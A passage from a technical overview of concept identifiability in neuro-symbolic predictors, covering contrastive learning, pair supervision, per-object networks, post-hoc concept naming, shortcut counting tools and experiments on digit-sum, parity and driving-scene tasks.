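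The 2026 overview gives the same argument for XOR. It also reports a general 2025 proof by van Krieken and co-authors that, for most inference layers, predictors with this design cannot represent uncertainty about which shortcut they have learned. This result holds whether or not the true concepts are independent across scenes.

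## Techniques from representation learning applied to concept grounding

Developers of a neuro-symbolic predictor can use training techniques from representation learning without assuming that the factors are independent. They can train on altered copies of images, compare pairs of scenes, give each object its own network, name the concepts after training, or select data by concept. Most of the theorems behind these techniques concern continuous factors without fixed names, so the guarantees may be weaker for a concept such as "pedestrian". The three small tasks show how much of each guarantee remains. Counts without a cited source come from checking the concept maps by hand.

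### Altered copies of the same image

Contrastive learning compares two altered copies of each image, which a program makes by cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours, for example. The loss rewards similar outputs for the two copies and different outputs for different images. For a batch of images, the widely used InfoNCE loss is

L = −Σ<sub>i</sub> log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ) ]

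where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the outputs for the two copies of image i, sim measures how similar two outputs are, and a lower temperature τ makes differences in similarity count for more.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, explain what such training recovers. They divide the hidden factors into content c, which the alterations never change, and style s, which they may change. The two copies are then f(c, s) and f(c, s̃), with the same smooth, invertible mixing function f. Under these assumptions, the encoder recovers the content as a block, meaning up to any invertible function. The content factors may depend on one another and may also influence the style.

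One part of the loss rewards agreement between copies. This removes style such as brightness, because an output that depended on brightness would differ between copies with different brightness. The other part, the denominator, rewards outputs that spread evenly over the available space. A smooth encoder whose output has as many dimensions as the content can achieve this only if it maps different contents to different outputs.

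The theorem does not separate the content factors from one another, because every alteration leaves all of them unchanged. For two binary concepts, block recovery would leave six valid maps for OR, four for XOR and two for the sum, the same numbers as perfect reconstruction.

Even this guarantee needs care when concepts are discrete, because an extractor that outputs probabilities can also raise the entropy of its average prediction by being uncertain. Suppose pedestrians appear in 10 per cent of driving scenes and red lights in 30 per cent, independently. If an extractor reads every scene correctly, its average prediction has an entropy of 1.35 bits. Another extractor might give each of the three "stop" vectors a probability of 1/3 in every stop scene. It cannot tell the stop scenes apart, but it treats both copies of every image alike, predicts every label correctly, and has an average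 prediction with a higher entropy, 1.54 bits.

InfoNCE penalises this extractor because it compares individual images, but it also treats two images with the same concepts as different. In a batch of 256 images with four equally common concept vectors, about 64 images share each vector, and a correct extractor has to give all of them the same output. At a low temperature, the correct extractor's loss is therefore about log 64 per image. Merging two vectors would raise this to about log 128 for the affected images, so the loss still discourages collapse. However, if the alterations never change how light the scene is, time of day is content in the theorem's terms, and an extractor could also reach a loss of about log 64 by dividing the stop scenes into three equal groups by time of day.

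An alteration that changes a concept can also turn that concept into style. If colour changes make some red lights look green, the encoder learns to ignore the colour of the light. In the sum task, mirroring an image of a 0 beside a 1 swaps the digits. Training would then push the model to give (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same concepts, and the sum rule would not prevent this because both pairs add up to 1. Marconato and colleagues likewise warn that rotating a digit can turn it into a different one.

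Bortolotti and colleagues applied InfoNCE to the predicted concept distribution in neuro-symbolic tasks. This reduced collapse but did not improve the concepts. One possible reason is that their measure of collapse depends on how many of the possible values the model predicts at least once. A model can predict all ten digit values and still assign several of them to the same digit.

### Pairs that share a concept

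To separate the content factors, a learner needs pairs in which some of them change. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, study three kinds of supervision that can provide this information:

- **Restricted labelling** gives the values of some factors but not others.
- **Match pairing** gives two observations that share the value of a known factor, without revealing the value. For example, it may be easier to find photographs of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses.
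- **Rank pairing** gives two observations and the answer to whether a factor is at least as large in the first as in the second.

They split disentanglement into two properties. Suppose a model that draws shapes has a dial for size. The dial is consistent if the size never changes while the dial stays still, and restricted if turning it changes nothing except the size. For a concept map with outputs α₁ and α₂, the corresponding conditions on the first concept are

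α₁(g₁, g₂) = α₁(g₁, g₂′) (consistency)

α₂(g₁, g₂) = α₂(g₁′, g₂) (restrictiveness)

for all values of the concepts. A map can satisfy one condition without the other. The map that sends (g₁, g₂) to (g₁, g₁ XOR g₂) is consistent for the first concept, since its first output is always g₁. It is not restricted, because a change in g₁ also changes the second output. Even perfect labels for "pedestrian" would therefore leave open whether the model's "red light" depends on pedestrians.

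Shu and colleagues derive rules for combining such guarantees. Consistency for a set of factors is the same as restrictiveness for all the others, so consistency for every single factor is enough for full disentanglement. Guarantees for overlapping sets also combine. For example, the pairs in one collection might share the pedestrians and the light, and the pairs in another might share the light and the obstacles. The first collection prevents the predicted light from depending on obstacles, and the second prevents it from depending on pedestrians, so together they make it depend only on the light. The argument holds only if the data is varied enough. If pedestrians and obstacles always appeared together, the predicted light could depend on both without violating either condition.

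Their framework allows discrete factors and assumes a generative model that reproduces the whole distribution of the data. A neuro-symbolic predictor has no such generator, but its developers can penalize predictions for a pair that contradict what they know about the pair. The table shows how many concept maps remain under this penalty, assuming the pairs cover all combinations of concepts.

| Rule | Labels only | Pairs matched on the first concept | Pairs matched on each concept | Pairs ranked by the first concept |
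|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| OR | 27 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| XOR | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Match pairing alone does not prevent collapse, because a constant concept agrees on every pair. Without a rule, 12 of the 16 maps in the third column of numbers have at least one constant concept. The task labels remove all 12 under each of the three rules. Under OR and the sum, they also remove the reversals, which match pairing permits because it provides no concept values. Under XOR, the map that reverses both concepts remains.

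Rank pairing is more informative for binary concepts than for continuous ones. If "pedestrian" can only be 0 or 1, and its value is lower in the first scene than in the second, then the first value must be 0 and the second 1, so the comparison reveals both concept labels. For a continuous factor such as distance, comparisons reveal only the order of the values.

Match pairing requires someone to know which concept a pair shares. A 2020 paper by Locatello and co-authors also uses several views of the same scene, and Marconato and colleagues suggest this technique for keeping a predictor's concepts from mixing when the architecture cannot prevent it. They caution that the formal guarantees may not apply, and they do not include the technique among the ten strategies whose results they compare.

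The small tasks show one way a guarantee could fail. Suppose the only information about each pair is that its two scenes share at least one concept, and the learner's predictions must do the same. This reduces the number of valid maps for OR from 27 to 6, but removes none for XOR or the sum. Under XOR, two scenes that differ in one concept have different labels, so any valid map must give them vectors that differ in exactly one concept, even if it merges other scenes. The pairs help here only if something else prevents collapse.

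### A separate network for each object

Match pairing makes each predicted concept depend on one true concept. The architecture can impose the same restriction if each concept belongs to a different object. In MNIST-Addition, the developers can cut the image in two, give the left half to one network and the right half to another, and use the outputs as the two digits. The concept map then has the form

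α(g₁, g₂) = (α₁(g₁), α₂(g₂))

Processing each digit separately removes most candidate maps before training starts. Two digits from 0 to 9 form 100 vectors, so an unrestricted extractor has 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible maps. Using a separate network for each digit reduces this to 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰, and applying the same network to each digit reduces it to 10¹⁰.

For the small tasks, separate networks leave one valid map for OR, two for XOR and one for the sum. Pairs matched on each concept give the same counts, as did the single shared network considered earlier, so sharing the network makes no difference for these tasks, but it does for the parity of three bits. Separate networks could reverse any two of the bits without changing the parity, so four maps are valid, including the identity. A shared network has to reverse all three bits or none, and reversing all three changes the parity, so only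 the identity is valid. In experiments from 2023, Marconato and colleagues found no shortcuts on this task once the extractor processed the bits separately, as expected from the count for a shared network.

Neuro-symbolic researchers often use this technique, as Bortolotti and colleagues point out. It has three limits:

- It does not separate concepts of the same object. If the label is 1 when a shape is red or square, one network sees both properties, and all 27 valid maps for OR return.
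- It does not make up for missing combinations. Even with a shared reader, the version of MNIST-Addition that never pairs an even digit with an odd one has many wrong readings.
- Someone has to isolate the objects first. For driving scenes, Marconato and colleagues note, this means using bounding boxes, which are seldom available, or an object detector, which makes mistakes of its own.

Researchers working on object-centric representations study when a model can find the objects without such help. Lachapelle and co-authors, for example, study additive decoders. If their theorem held for binary concepts as well as continuous factors, it would rule out all but the eight maps that exchange or reverse concepts. Two of these are valid under OR, four under XOR and two under the sum.

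Cutting the image by hand leaves fewer maps because it also fixes the order of the concepts. The first network always receives the left digit, whereas a model that finds its own objects could put either digit first. For digits, an additional rule about position could restore the order. In a driving scene, restoring it would require identifying which object is the traffic light, which is much of what the concept "red light" was meant to capture.

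### Naming concepts after training

Another approach is to leave the order and values of the concepts unknown during training and name the concepts afterwards with a few labelled examples. The usual tool is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one assignment between two lists. Bortolotti and colleagues use it to match predicted concepts to true ones by correlation.

Suppose the first learned concept has a correlation of 0.9 with "pedestrian" and 0.8 with "red light", and the second has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1. Matching the highest correlation first would assign "pedestrian" to the first concept and "red light" to the second, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm swaps the names, for a total of 1.6. For binary concepts, the user must also allow for negative correlations, since a reversed concept has a correlation of −1 with the right name.

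If training has recovered the concepts up to order and values, very few labels are enough to identify them. For two binary concepts, there are eight possible maps between the learned and true concepts. One labelled image reduces these to two, and a second labelled image that differs from the first in exactly one concept leaves only one. This step doesn't require a knowledge base. A user with a fixed rule must either rename the concepts before applying it, or train with a learned rule and then translate both the concepts and the learned rule.

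The procedure gives misleading results if the concepts mix. In the earlier example, the model's first concept is g₁ XOR g₂ and its second is g₁. If pedestrians appear in 10 per cent of scenes and red lights in 30 per cent, the second concept has a correlation of 1 with "pedestrian", so the first is named "red light", with a correlation of 0.77. The first concept is then correct in the 90 per cent of scenes without a pedestrian and wrong in every scene with one. A table that translates whole concept vectors could repair this model, but the user would need labelled examples of nearly all the vectors to fill it in.

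After collapse, no translation can restore the lost distinctions. If the model maps every stop scene to (0, 1), the most accurate translation of (0, 1) is the most common kind of stop scene, a red light with no pedestrians. With the same frequencies, this gives the right concept vector in 90 per cent of scenes and the wrong one in the 10 per cent with pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend first preventing collapse, for example by contrastive learning or reconstruction, and then renaming the concepts with a procedure from Fokkema and colleagues (2025). Researchers already match concepts afterwards in neuro-symbolic experiments, but the match is reliable only if something else has prevented both collapse and mixing.

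### Labelled examples as anchors

The same few labels can do more if the model uses them during training. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, build on prototype-based grounding, which compares images with a few labelled examples. Their method, Soft-PNet, works as follows:

1. A solver or another program generates combinations of concept values that satisfy the rules, and stores them before training.
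2. For each concept value, the network embeds one labelled image and several altered copies of it. The average of these embeddings is the value's prototype.
3. The probability that a new image x shows the value c depends on how close its embedding f(x) is to the prototype z̄<sub>c</sub>. It is proportional to exp(−‖f(x) − z̄<sub>c</sub>‖²).
4. From the stored combinations, the method selects several that agree with the image's label. Each gets a weight proportional to p<sup>1/γ</sup>, where p is its probability and γ is a temperature. A random search keeps replacing some of the candidates with others that fit the label.
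5. Training moves the predicted concepts towards the weighted average of the candidates.

To see what the label adds, take a stop scene in which the prototypes give a pedestrian a probability of 0.8 and a red light 0.3. The three combinations that mean "stop" have the following weights.

| Combination | Probability from prototypes | Weight, γ = 1 | Weight, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
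| Red light only | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

With γ = 1, the training targets are 0.93 for the pedestrian and 0.35 for the red light. Both are higher than before because the label rules out a scene with neither. With γ = 0.5, the targets are 0.99 and 0.16, so the method favors the best candidate more strongly. If the prototypes were misleading, the same step would strengthen the error.

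The anchors supply information that the rules lack. An earlier method also samples combinations that fit the label, but it relies only on the network's own predictions, which carry no information about the images at the start of training. On the even-odd version of MNIST-Addition, digit accuracy was 27 per cent for the earlier method and 96 per cent for Soft-PNet. Galván-López and colleagues also tested Soft-PNet on small Sudoku boards and on patterns of coloured shapes.

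The anchors can remove exchanges and reversals because they show what each value looks like. This works only if the images of each value cluster around its prototype. A single photograph of a pedestrian in daylight might not represent pedestrians at night well, and no rule about stopping would correct the resulting errors.

### Selecting data by concept

Interventions can separate factors, but they are often impossible with existing data. Rajendran and co-authors (2024) replace them with conditioning, which means selecting the observations in which a concept has a certain value. Bortolotti and colleagues cite this as related work but did not test it. They describe it as a theory of concepts that a model's representation encodes linearly, and note that it needs several environments and does not cover task labels.

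The two operations can have different effects. Sending actors across the road at random times does not change the traffic lights' schedule. Selecting existing footage that contains pedestrians also makes red lights more common in the sample, because pedestrians tend to cross when cars have to wait.

For discrete concepts, selection can be easier to use. Suppose a search tool returns 80 per cent of all scenes with a pedestrian and 5 per cent of those without, whatever else they show. Let F mean that the tool returns a scene. By Bayes' rule,

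p(x | F) / p(x) = p(F | g₁) / p(F)

If pedestrians appear in 10 per cent of scenes, p(F) is 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125, so the ratio is 6.4 for scenes with a pedestrian and 0.4 for scenes without one. A learner can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to distinguish selected scenes from the full collection, much as in time-contrastive learning, where the classifier distinguishes segments of a recording.

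An intervention on pedestrians gives a less direct signal. Take the earlier example of dependent concepts, in which 3 per cent of scenes show only a pedestrian, 27 per cent only a red light and 7 per cent both. If actors now cross in half of all scenes, whatever the light, the density ratio is

p̃(g₁) / p(g₁ | g₂)

For scenes with a pedestrian, the ratio is 11 without a red light and about 2.4 with one. For scenes without a pedestrian, it is about 0.5 without a red light and about 0.6 with one. Each of the four kinds of scene has a different ratio, but the ratio alone is not enough to identify which two have a pedestrian.

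With a second search for red lights, the learner could recover both concepts, even in this example, where the test for independent concepts selected a wrong map. The developers could also name the concepts, because they know what they searched for and that the tool returns such scenes more often than others. Selecting scenes by the task's label works the same way, but the resulting ratio reveals only whether the car must stop.

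Adding the selected scenes to the training set would not by itself remove any valid maps for OR, just as adding data from a second city would not. The developers would also have to train the concepts to predict the ratios and assume that each search depends on only one concept. If the tool found pedestrians mainly in daylight, the ratio would also reflect the time of day, and the model's "pedestrian" concept could contain the same error.

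## Techniques from reasoning-shortcut research that representation learning could use

An identifiability theorem in ICA covers a whole class of problems, but it guarantees nothing for a dataset that fails one of its conditions. Researchers who study reasoning shortcuts have built tools that count or list the wrong solutions of an individual task before anyone trains a model, and predictors that indicate which concepts remain ambiguous. Both are designed for neuro-symbolic tasks, so this section discusses applying them to latent factors only as a possibility, using small examples checked by hand.

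### Counting solutions before training

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts. It includes a program called countrss, which counts the valid maps of a task:

1. Create a Boolean variable for every pair of a true value and a predicted value. The variable is 1 if the model turns the first into the second.
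2. Require each true value to have exactly one predicted value.
3. For every combination of true values that occurs in training, add the constraint that the predicted values lead to the correct label under the rule.
4. Pass all the constraints to a model counter, a program that counts the ways to satisfy a logical formula.

In the driving task, the swapped map corresponds to the following variables.

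| True value | Pedestrian | No pedestrian | Red light | No red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red light | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No red light | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a scene with only a pedestrian, the first and last rows give "red light" and "no pedestrian", which still means "stop". The other three combinations also keep their labels, so the counter includes this map. A map that gets the light right but always outputs "no pedestrian" fails on the same scene.

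This encoding is compact because it treats each concept separately. Two digits from 0 to 9 have 20 values in total, so they need 20 × 20 = 400 variables. An unrestricted extractor would need one variable for every pair of concept vectors, or 100 × 100 = 10,000. For 21 binary concepts, the compact encoding needs 1,764 variables and an unrestricted extractor would need about 4 × 10¹². The method therefore has to assume an extractor that keeps the concepts apart, as Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 overview.

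Bortolotti and colleagues tested countrss on the AND and the XOR of three bits.

| Training data | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One example with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

These numbers can be checked by hand. Each predicted bit depends on a different true bit, which allows 3! = 6 orders. Each predicted bit can copy its true bit, flip it, or stay fixed at 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 choices for each order and 384 maps in total. With all eight combinations, AND leaves only the six maps that copy every bit, one for each order. XOR also allows a model to flip any two bits, so each order has four versions. The paper calls all of these maps shortcuts, but its totals include the identity.

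Its appendix also gives a formula for unrestricted extractors, but the formula counts too many maps because it multiplies once for each concept vector instead of once for each label. For the XOR of two bits, it gives 256, the number of all possible maps, although only 16 are valid.

Exact counting takes a lot of computation in larger tasks, so for these countrss uses an approximate counter, whose estimate is close to the exact number with high probability. The number of constraints also grows with the number of combinations of concept values. Takemura and colleagues point out that one rsbench task has 18 concepts with three values each, which gives 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, combinations.

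### Counting with discretised factors

Bortolotti and colleagues suggest using rsbench to test whether a method identifies latent concepts from labels alone. Its counter of reasoning shortcuts could also help in representation learning, but researchers would have to replace the rule with the assumptions of an ICA or causal method.

Some assumptions are easy to write as constraints. If the images in each pair differ in exactly one factor, the predictions for them must also differ in exactly one. If the order of a traffic light's phases is known, the predicted phases must follow that order. Independence is harder to encode because it concerns how often combinations occur, so the solver would have to calculate with probabilities.

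The compact encoding also excludes maps that mix factors, which are the main problem in ICA. Testing for mixing requires the larger encoding, which, with ten intervals per factor, needs 10,000 variables for two factors and 10¹⁰ for five.

Continuous factors are also difficult for countrss, which assumes that each true value has a single predicted value. Suppose a factor is uniform between 0 and 1, a model learns its square, and both are split into two intervals at 0.5. The model maps 0.6 to 0.36 and 0.8 to 0.64, so both true values are in the upper interval but only one of the learned values is. Splitting each variable at its own median solves this, since squaring preserves the order of positive numbers.

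Medians do not help when factors are mixed. A 30-degree rotation spreads the points of one cell over several others, so no map between cells can represent it. A count could therefore find only a few solutions when infinitely many rotations fit the data. It could also include maps that no continuous encoder can represent. For example, ten intervals can be reordered in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways, but a continuous change of scale can only keep their order or reverse it. The method is better suited to factors that are discrete from the start, such as those studied by Kong and colleagues.

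### Deciding whether the solution is unique

A developer who only needs to know whether any wrong solution exists can use He and Li's 2025 criterion, under which a task is learnable exactly when its associated constraint problem has one solution. According to Marconato and colleagues, He and Li also showed that if there are several solutions, the disagreement between them controls the concept error that remains with unlimited data.

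For example, in the earlier task with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, the three solutions agree on 0 and 1 but disagree on 2, 3 and 4. A user could therefore rely on the digits 0 and 1 even though the task as a whole has shortcuts.

He and Li count only solutions that differ on the training distribution, whereas the overview also counts maps that are wrong only on combinations missing from training.

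Takemura and colleagues check whether the intended assignment is the only one that satisfies the constraints by forbidding it and using a solver to search for another. They also study a simpler test, the discrimination property. A set of constraints has this property if swapping two concept values never turns one valid assignment into another. The property is necessary for uniqueness, because a swap that produced another valid assignment would give a second solution.

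The discrimination property does not guarantee a unique solution. Their counterexample is the earlier task of three outputs that count up, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values turns a solution into a sequence that counts down, so the task has the property, but it has three solutions.

The even-odd version of MNIST-Addition shows the same gap. The solver found 35 shortcuts besides the intended reading, matching the total of 36 readings derived earlier by hand. If no two digits may share a value, one shortcut remains. It swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. None of these swaps preserves the sums on its own, so the task has the discrimination property but not a unique solution.

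Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding uniqueness is coNP-complete. A second solution is easy to check once found, but all known general methods for proving that none exists can take exponential time. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is believed to be harder. In their experiments with up to 21 outputs, each search took about half a second or less, but they limited each one to 10,000 solutions. For the driving tasks and the tasks with geometric objects, they also replaced the training data with two to eight made-up examples. Adding constraints can only remove solutions, so a unique answer would still hold for the full data, but some of the shortcuts they found might disappear.

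For ICA, the search would have to exclude every permitted reordering and change of values, not just the identity. With two binary concepts and a one-to-one map, it would then find no maps under XOR or the sum, but four under OR that mix the concepts. The discrimination property would not help with continuous factors. A map that swaps two values and leaves all others in place is not continuous, so if the encoders are continuous, every problem passes the test, even one with infinitely many solutions.

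If several solutions remain, the list can be used to choose what to label. Takemura and colleagues prove that distinguishing N candidates requires at least log<sub>r</sub> N labels, rounded up, if each label has r possible values. They suggest labelling the output on which the remaining candidates give the most different answers. If ICA has recovered two binary concepts up to order and values, there are eight candidates, and an image can be fully labelled in four ways. At least two labelled images are therefore needed, and two were enough in the earlier example of naming concepts after training.

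### Reporting the ambiguity that remains

An ICA method usually returns one set of factors, even if others would fit equally well. Two neuro-symbolic methods try to represent the alternatives as well. The first, bears, which Marconato and co-authors introduced in 2024, trains several concept extractors to predict the labels correctly but disagree about the concepts where possible. It then averages their predictions. Marconato and colleagues measure the disagreement by the entropy of this average,

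H( (1/r) Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub>(c | x) )

where r is the number of extractors and p<sub>j</sub> is the prediction of extractor j. Suppose other information has reduced the OR task to the identity and the exchange, and each of two extractors has learned one of them.

| Scene | First extractor | Second extractor | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 bits |
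| Pedestrian only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 bit |
| Red light only | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 bit |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 bits |

Both extractors predict every label correctly, but their average is uncertain about the concepts when there is exactly one reason to stop, so a user should not trust the concepts in that case. Unlike a single extractor that treats the concepts as independent, the average can express this uncertainty, because concepts that are independent in each of two predictions can be dependent in their mixture. Averaging relies on the earlier result that, in probabilistic predictors, a mixture of valid maps is also valid.

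Disagreement between extractors that fit the task perfectly shows that the task has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because the extractors might all have learned the same shortcut. Training them to disagree is meant to make this less likely.

NeSyDM (van Krieken et al., 2026) serves the same purpose using a single diffusion model. The model generates its output in several steps, so the value it generates for one concept can depend on the value of another. For a scene with only a pedestrian, it could produce (1, 0) half of the time and (0, 1) the other half, but never (0, 0).

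Both methods rely on each name meaning the same thing in every solution. If two ICA models recover waiting times of 1 and 3 in opposite orders, averaging their outputs gives 2 and 2, although both models are right by the usual standard. Researchers would first have to match the factors and their scales across models. Under XOR, the identity and the reversal together give every concept an entropy of 1 bit, but an ICA researcher would not call this ambiguity.

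The entropy measure also assumes a finite number of values. For a continuous factor, differential entropy depends on the unit, so doubling the scale adds 1 bit without making anything less certain. If every rotation of two Gaussian factors fits, the average of the recovered factors over all angles is 0 for every observation, so a useful report would have to describe the range of possible rotations instead.

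### Naming recovered factors with rules

A rule can also help after training. Suppose an ICA method has recovered binary factors up to order and values. A developer can then try each possible naming, apply the rule, and keep the namings that predict the task labels correctly. This needs task labels but, unlike the matching procedure described earlier, no concept labels.

The compact encoding in countrss suits this problem because it can require each predicted concept to depend on a different true one. With three bits there are 3! × 2³ = 48 possible namings. The AND rule leaves six, which fixes each concept's values but not the order of the concepts, and XOR leaves 24. With 21 binary concepts there are about 10²⁶ namings, too many to try one by one, so a developer would need a solver.

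A rule that treats two continuous factors differently may still not determine which is which. One of Bortolotti and colleagues' example equations is y = 2c₁ + c₂. If both concepts are digits from 0 to 9 and all pairs occur, this rule does determine which is which, because a model that exchanged them would have to double the first digit to get the right result, and twice 9 is not a digit.

Suppose a taxi fare is 2 euros per kilometre plus 1 euro per minute, and an ICA method has recovered the distance and duration of each ride on unknown scales. A ride of 5 kilometres and 20 minutes costs 30 euros. If the developer mistakes half the duration for the distance and twice the distance for the duration, the ride becomes 10 kilometres and 10 minutes, which also costs 30 euros. The fare stays correct for every ride, because the unknown scales can compensate for the different prices. Knowing the unit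 of one factor would rule out this swap.

Naming by rules also requires that the factors not be mixed, and the labels reveal a mixture only under some rules. If ICA returned one of the 16 mixing maps for two binary concepts, no naming would fit the XOR or sum labels, and the developer would notice the error. Under OR, two namings would always fit, because the labels single out only (0, 0) and reversing the right factors is enough to name that combination correctly, however the other three are named.

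## How far trained models match the theory

The identifiability theorems apply to models that fit the full data distribution perfectly. Real training uses a finite sample and does not fit it perfectly. The number of valid maps also does not determine which one training will reach. Experiments can check whether models recover the concepts when a task has no shortcuts, and how often they learn the wrong concepts when it has many.

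### The sum of two digits and its parity

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of model on pairs of handwritten digits, with all 100 combinations in the training data. In every model, the same network processed both digits. The label was the sum in one task and whether the sum was odd in the other.

Under these conditions the sum task has no shortcuts, even if the model learns the rule. If the network gave two digits a and b the same value, the rule would receive the same input for (a, a) and (b, b), which have different sums. The parity task has many shortcuts, because the network can replace any digit with another of the same parity.

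The table gives average F1 scores over five runs, where 1 is the maximum. Before scoring the concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues matched the learned digit values to the true ones, so a consistent renaming does not lower the concept score.

| Model | Rule | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | given | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
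| Concept bottleneck model | learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | learned | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| DeepProbLog variant | learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| bears variant | learned | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Self-explaining network | learned | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

On the sum task, four of the six models have concept scores above 0.9. The bears variant trades some accuracy for better estimates of its own uncertainty. The self-explaining network applies a different rule to each input, so the identifiability theorem does not cover it. DeepProbLog's two scores are consistent, since a network that classifies each digit correctly 99 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, classifies both correctly in 0.99² = 98 per cent of pairs.

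The theorem also assumes extremality, which a concept bottleneck model need not satisfy. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this assumption on a model trained to predict the sum. It held for 95 per cent of pairs of concept vectors with different labels, and in the rest the violation was at most about 0.0014 in probability.

On the parity task, every model predicts the labels well, but none recovers the concepts. Even DeepProbLog, which has the correct rule, scores only 0.43 on concept recovery. Four of the five models that learn the rule do worse, and the self-explaining network does about as well.

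The score of 0.07 matches that of a model that reduces each digit to its parity. Such a model uses only two of the ten digit values, each for five different digits. After matching, it gets two digits right, so its accuracy is about 20 per cent. For each of these two digits, recall is 1 and precision is 1/5, so the F1 score is 1/3. The other eight digits score 0, so the average is 0.067. Deep Symbolic Learning and the DeepProbLog variant also have accuracies of 20 and 22 per cent, and leave 80 per cent of the digit values unused.

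### Shortcuts in larger tasks

The good results on the sum require the shared network. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained models that processed all the concepts together, kept only those with a likelihood of at least 0.95, and counted how many of them had learned a shortcut.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
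| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, concepts processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For XOR, the models received the true bits instead of images, so their errors cannot come from misreading images. The number of shortcuts alone does not give the probability that a model learns one. For the sum task, an unrestricted extractor has about 5 × 10⁷⁸ valid maps, only one of which is correct, yet about one in six of the Semantic Loss models learned it.

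Bortolotti and colleagues also used Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A detector isolated the two to four objects in each scene, and each model predicted their shape, colour, material and size. All three models scored 0.99 on the labels, but between 0.19 and 0.25 on the concepts. The two that had to learn the rule scored 0.01 on it. The rule score comes from a random sample of 100 combinations of objects, because there are too many to test them all.

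On real driving scenes from BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog scored 0.69 on the labels and 0.44 on the concepts, and a concept bottleneck model scored 0.62 and 0.43. These scores are weaker evidence of shortcuts because neither model fits the labels well. Some errors may come from images that are hard to read.

### Why training tends to merge concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues attribute many of these failures to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn a simple function when a more complex one would fit equally well. For example, it is easier for a network to distinguish odd from even digits than to recognise all ten.

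Their counts of joint shortcuts suggest another reason why models merge concepts. The 64 ordinary shortcuts that they report for a small parity task belong to the digits 0 to 3, not 0 to 4 as their main text has it, and include the correct map, as a count by hand shows:

1. A network can keep the parity of every digit, in 2⁴ = 16 ways, or change the parity of every digit, also in 16 ways.
2. Either predicted digit may come from either image, which doubles the total to 64.

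The same method gives exactly 110,592 joint shortcuts. In 98,304 of them (89 per cent), the network uses only two of the four digit values. If rules that differ only on unused values count as one, the exact number is 120, close to the published estimate.

Merged concepts dominate the larger count because they leave most of the rule undetermined. With ten digits, the rule is a table of 100 entries, one for each pair of predicted values. A network that uses only m values fills in m² of these entries. If m is 2, the other 96 entries can be anything, so 2⁹⁶ rules fit the data, compared with only one if m is 10. If the same network reads both digits and every combination of a network and a fitting rule is weighted equally, about 99 per cent of the combinations use two, three or four digit values.

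The experimental results were similar. Deep Symbolic Learning and the DeepProbLog variant used two values, and the concept bottleneck model used three or four on average. When the rule is given, there are no free entries, and a valid map chosen at random would use 6.7 values on average. DeepProbLog with the given rule used about 6.4.

Training is not equally likely to produce every valid reading of the digits. In the version of MNIST-Addition that never pairs an even digit with an odd one, 11 of the 36 valid readings get at least five digits right. But in the 2023 experiments, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks had concept scores close to 0 over ten runs each. If every reading were equally likely, the chance that all 20 runs would misread every digit would be less than one in a thousand.

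Trained models also don't always merge concepts. The self-explaining network used nearly all ten digit values on the parity task, which Bortolotti and colleagues suggest is possible because its rule is flexible. On BDD-OIA, the concept bottleneck model also used most combinations of concepts, possibly because it fit poorly. The researchers expect that a penalty for complex rules would make it merge more of them.

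### Predictions for missing combinations

Wrong concepts and rules can go undetected until a model is tested on new combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on the parity task without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one, then tested them only on those pairs. Some models also received labels for the digits, or the correct output of the rule for each pair of true digit values.

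| Digit labels | Rule supervision | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

All the new pairs have an odd sum. A score of 0.01 therefore means the model is wrong almost every time, so it has learned something systematically false about these pairs.

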